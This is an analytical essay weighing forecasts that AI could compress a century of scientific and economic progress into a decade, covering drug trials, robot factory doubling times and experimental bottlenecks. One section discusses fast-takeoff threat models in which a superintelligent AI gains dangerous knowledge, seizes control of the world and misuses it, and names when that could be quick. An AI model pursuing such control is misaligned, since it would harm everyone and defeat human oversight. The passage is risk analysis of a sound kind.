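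He begins with major discoveries, such as CRISPR, most of which are new ways to measure or alter living things. He estimates that there is about one a year, and that together they arguably drive more than half of progress in biology. He thinks AI could make them at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than long experiments. Many could also have come earlier. Scientists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. And most of them do not depend on each other, so many teams can work at once.

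If major discoveries drive half of progress and come ten times as fast, while the other half stays at today's pace, biology goes 5.5 times as fast. Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress, near the bottom of his range. Reaching the top of the range would require almost everything else to speed up too, including the trials.

Amodei allows about a year per drug and "a few tries". That is plausible for a drug against an acute infection, since the fastest programme worked out earlier takes 11.5 months. For a drug that prevents heart attacks, the fastest programme takes 49 months, so only two tries fit into ten years. He also predicts that the human lifespan will double to about 150 years, which nobody could confirm within the decade. He says that reliable biomarkers of ageing may be what the field needs most. His forecast is therefore easier to believe for discoveries than for treatments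 with proven long-term effects.

He doubts that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, partly because so many things would have to go right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of new microscopes and laboratories.

Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, because it considers human imperfections and legal and institutional constraints more binding than he does. The disagreement is mostly about delays that people could shorten by changing the rules.

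In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) of Forethought, an Oxford organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, make a similar forecast for all technology. They think AI will more likely than not bring a century of technological progress in a decade. They calculate that this would require research effort to grow at least 600-fold over the decade. The number is so large because ideas get harder to find and researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows about ten million-fold in the decade after it matches human research effort.

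They accept that experiments, equipment and physical labour would hold this back, so they require ten times more research effort, or 10,000-fold in all. That still leaves a 1,000-fold margin. But extra research effort helps only where thinking can make up for missing experiments. If a decade has room for only five rounds of two-year tests, a thousand times more thinking does not add a sixth. It could make each round more informative, and they also argue that it would be worth devoting millions of years of AI labour to designing the best possible experiments and analysing the results.

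Their argument about averages is a stronger answer to the objection. Even with no progress in medicine or particle physics, they write, the decade could still bring a century's worth of progress if mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation moved fast enough. The speed required depends on how much the slow fields count. If half of progress by value comes from fields that stay at today's pace, the rest must move 19 times as fast to bring the average to ten times today's pace. If four-fifths comes from slow fields, the rest must move 46 times as fast.

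Fixed delays are also one reason why fields could not all speed up equally, and MacAskill and Moorhouse do not expect them to. To show what a tenfold acceleration means, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years, with about 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic bomb test. Workers built the first large reactor at Hanford, which made plutonium for the American bombs, in about eleven months. A tenth of that is 33 days, barely longer than the 28 days engineers usually wait before testing concrete.

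### How fast robots could build robots

Growth in output needs physical things as well as ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that once AI systems and dextrous robots can replace almost all skilled labour, factories will be able to build more robots, factories and power plants without waiting for human workers. They think growth would start fairly gradually because people would have to help build the first robots.

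Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, also of Forethought, estimated in 2025 that fully automated factories using today's technology could reproduce themselves about once a year, and that tiny machines might eventually do so in days or weeks. Damon Binder used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others, and also estimated a doubling time of about a year for an automated economy.

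The implications of these estimates depend on whether the year includes building time. A factory might need a year to make goods worth as much as itself, but if those goods then spend two years on a construction site, the economy does not double in a year. Input-output tables record purchases but not how long things take to build, so a calculation based on them needs a separate figure for the lag.

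If the year leaves out building time, the lagged growth formula shows how much difference it makes.

| Building time | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 100% |
| 1 year | 19 months | 56% |
| 2 years | 2 years | 41% |
| 5 years | 3.1 years | 25% |

New American factories take about two years to build, and many new plants need months more to reach full output. Growth would still stay above 30 per cent a year unless the total lag exceeded about 3.7 years. The fourth premise is therefore false for the yearly doubling, if the estimate is right about everything except the lag. It could still be true in an economy that depended heavily on slow projects, such as nuclear plants that take ten years or more to build.

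Fixed delays are a much stronger objection to faster growth. If the economy doubled every month while building still took a year, then by the same formula, annual investment would have to be about 34,000 times the value of all working capital. Monthly doubling is believable only if building times also fall to weeks, which is why Davidson and Hadshar's fastest figures involve a different kind of machine.

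### The case for an experimental bottleneck

Luuk states the case for delays more strongly than most, arguing that discovery through experiment has "irreducible temporal constraints that no amount of intelligence alone can overcome". Luuk is arguing against predictions of a very sudden AI takeover. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one that happens within "minutes, hours, or days".

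According to Luuk, such an event requires a superintelligent system that has enough knowledge to cause a catastrophe, turns that knowledge into control over the world, and misuses that control. If the system lacks the knowledge at the start, it must acquire it fast, by which Luuk means within minutes to a couple of weeks. The system cannot do this, however intelligent it is, when the missing knowledge can come only from physical experiments that take months or years.

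Luuk allows for two exceptions. The knowledge may already exist, so that the system only needs access to something dangerous, or every step may be digital, which makes trial and error quick.

This is a good argument against a transformation within weeks that relies on new physical technology. It does not contradict forecasts of a tenfold acceleration over a decade, because tests that take months can run many times in ten years. In Luuk's simulation of physical research, a near-perfect agent finished 8.9 times as fast as one that picked the best hypothesis only 10 per cent of the time, which is close to what Amodei expects. The match is partly a coincidence, because if ordinary researchers picked the best hypothesis half the time, even a perfect agent could be at most twice as fast. On the other hand, the agents test one hypothesis at a time, so the simulation leaves out the parallel work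 that Amodei relies on.

### Whether growth needs new slow tests

Both sides accept that some steps take a fixed time. They disagree about whether each round of growth needs new knowledge that only a slow physical test can provide.

If each doubling of the economy depends on new technology, the delays for testing add up. An economy that needed a new alloy for every doubling, for example, would have to wait years for creep tests each time. But if growth can come from making more of what already works, the tests have already been done. Proven designs exist for the steel, motors, solar panels and chips that a robot factory would need, and a company that copies an existing plant avoids most of the delays caused by design faults. Dextrous robots would be new, but their owners could replace those that wore out early instead of waiting ten years to learn how long they last.

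Copying has limits too. Mines run down, good sites fill up, and further growth may eventually need materials or energy sources that nobody has tested. The models of loop time do not show how many doublings are possible before then, which is an empirical question about resources.

The assumption matters less for output than for technology. A century of technological progress is by definition new knowledge, much of which would have to come from physical tests. In ten years, an economy that doubled every two years by copying would become 32 times as large, while a company developing a drug to prevent heart attacks would have time for two attempts.
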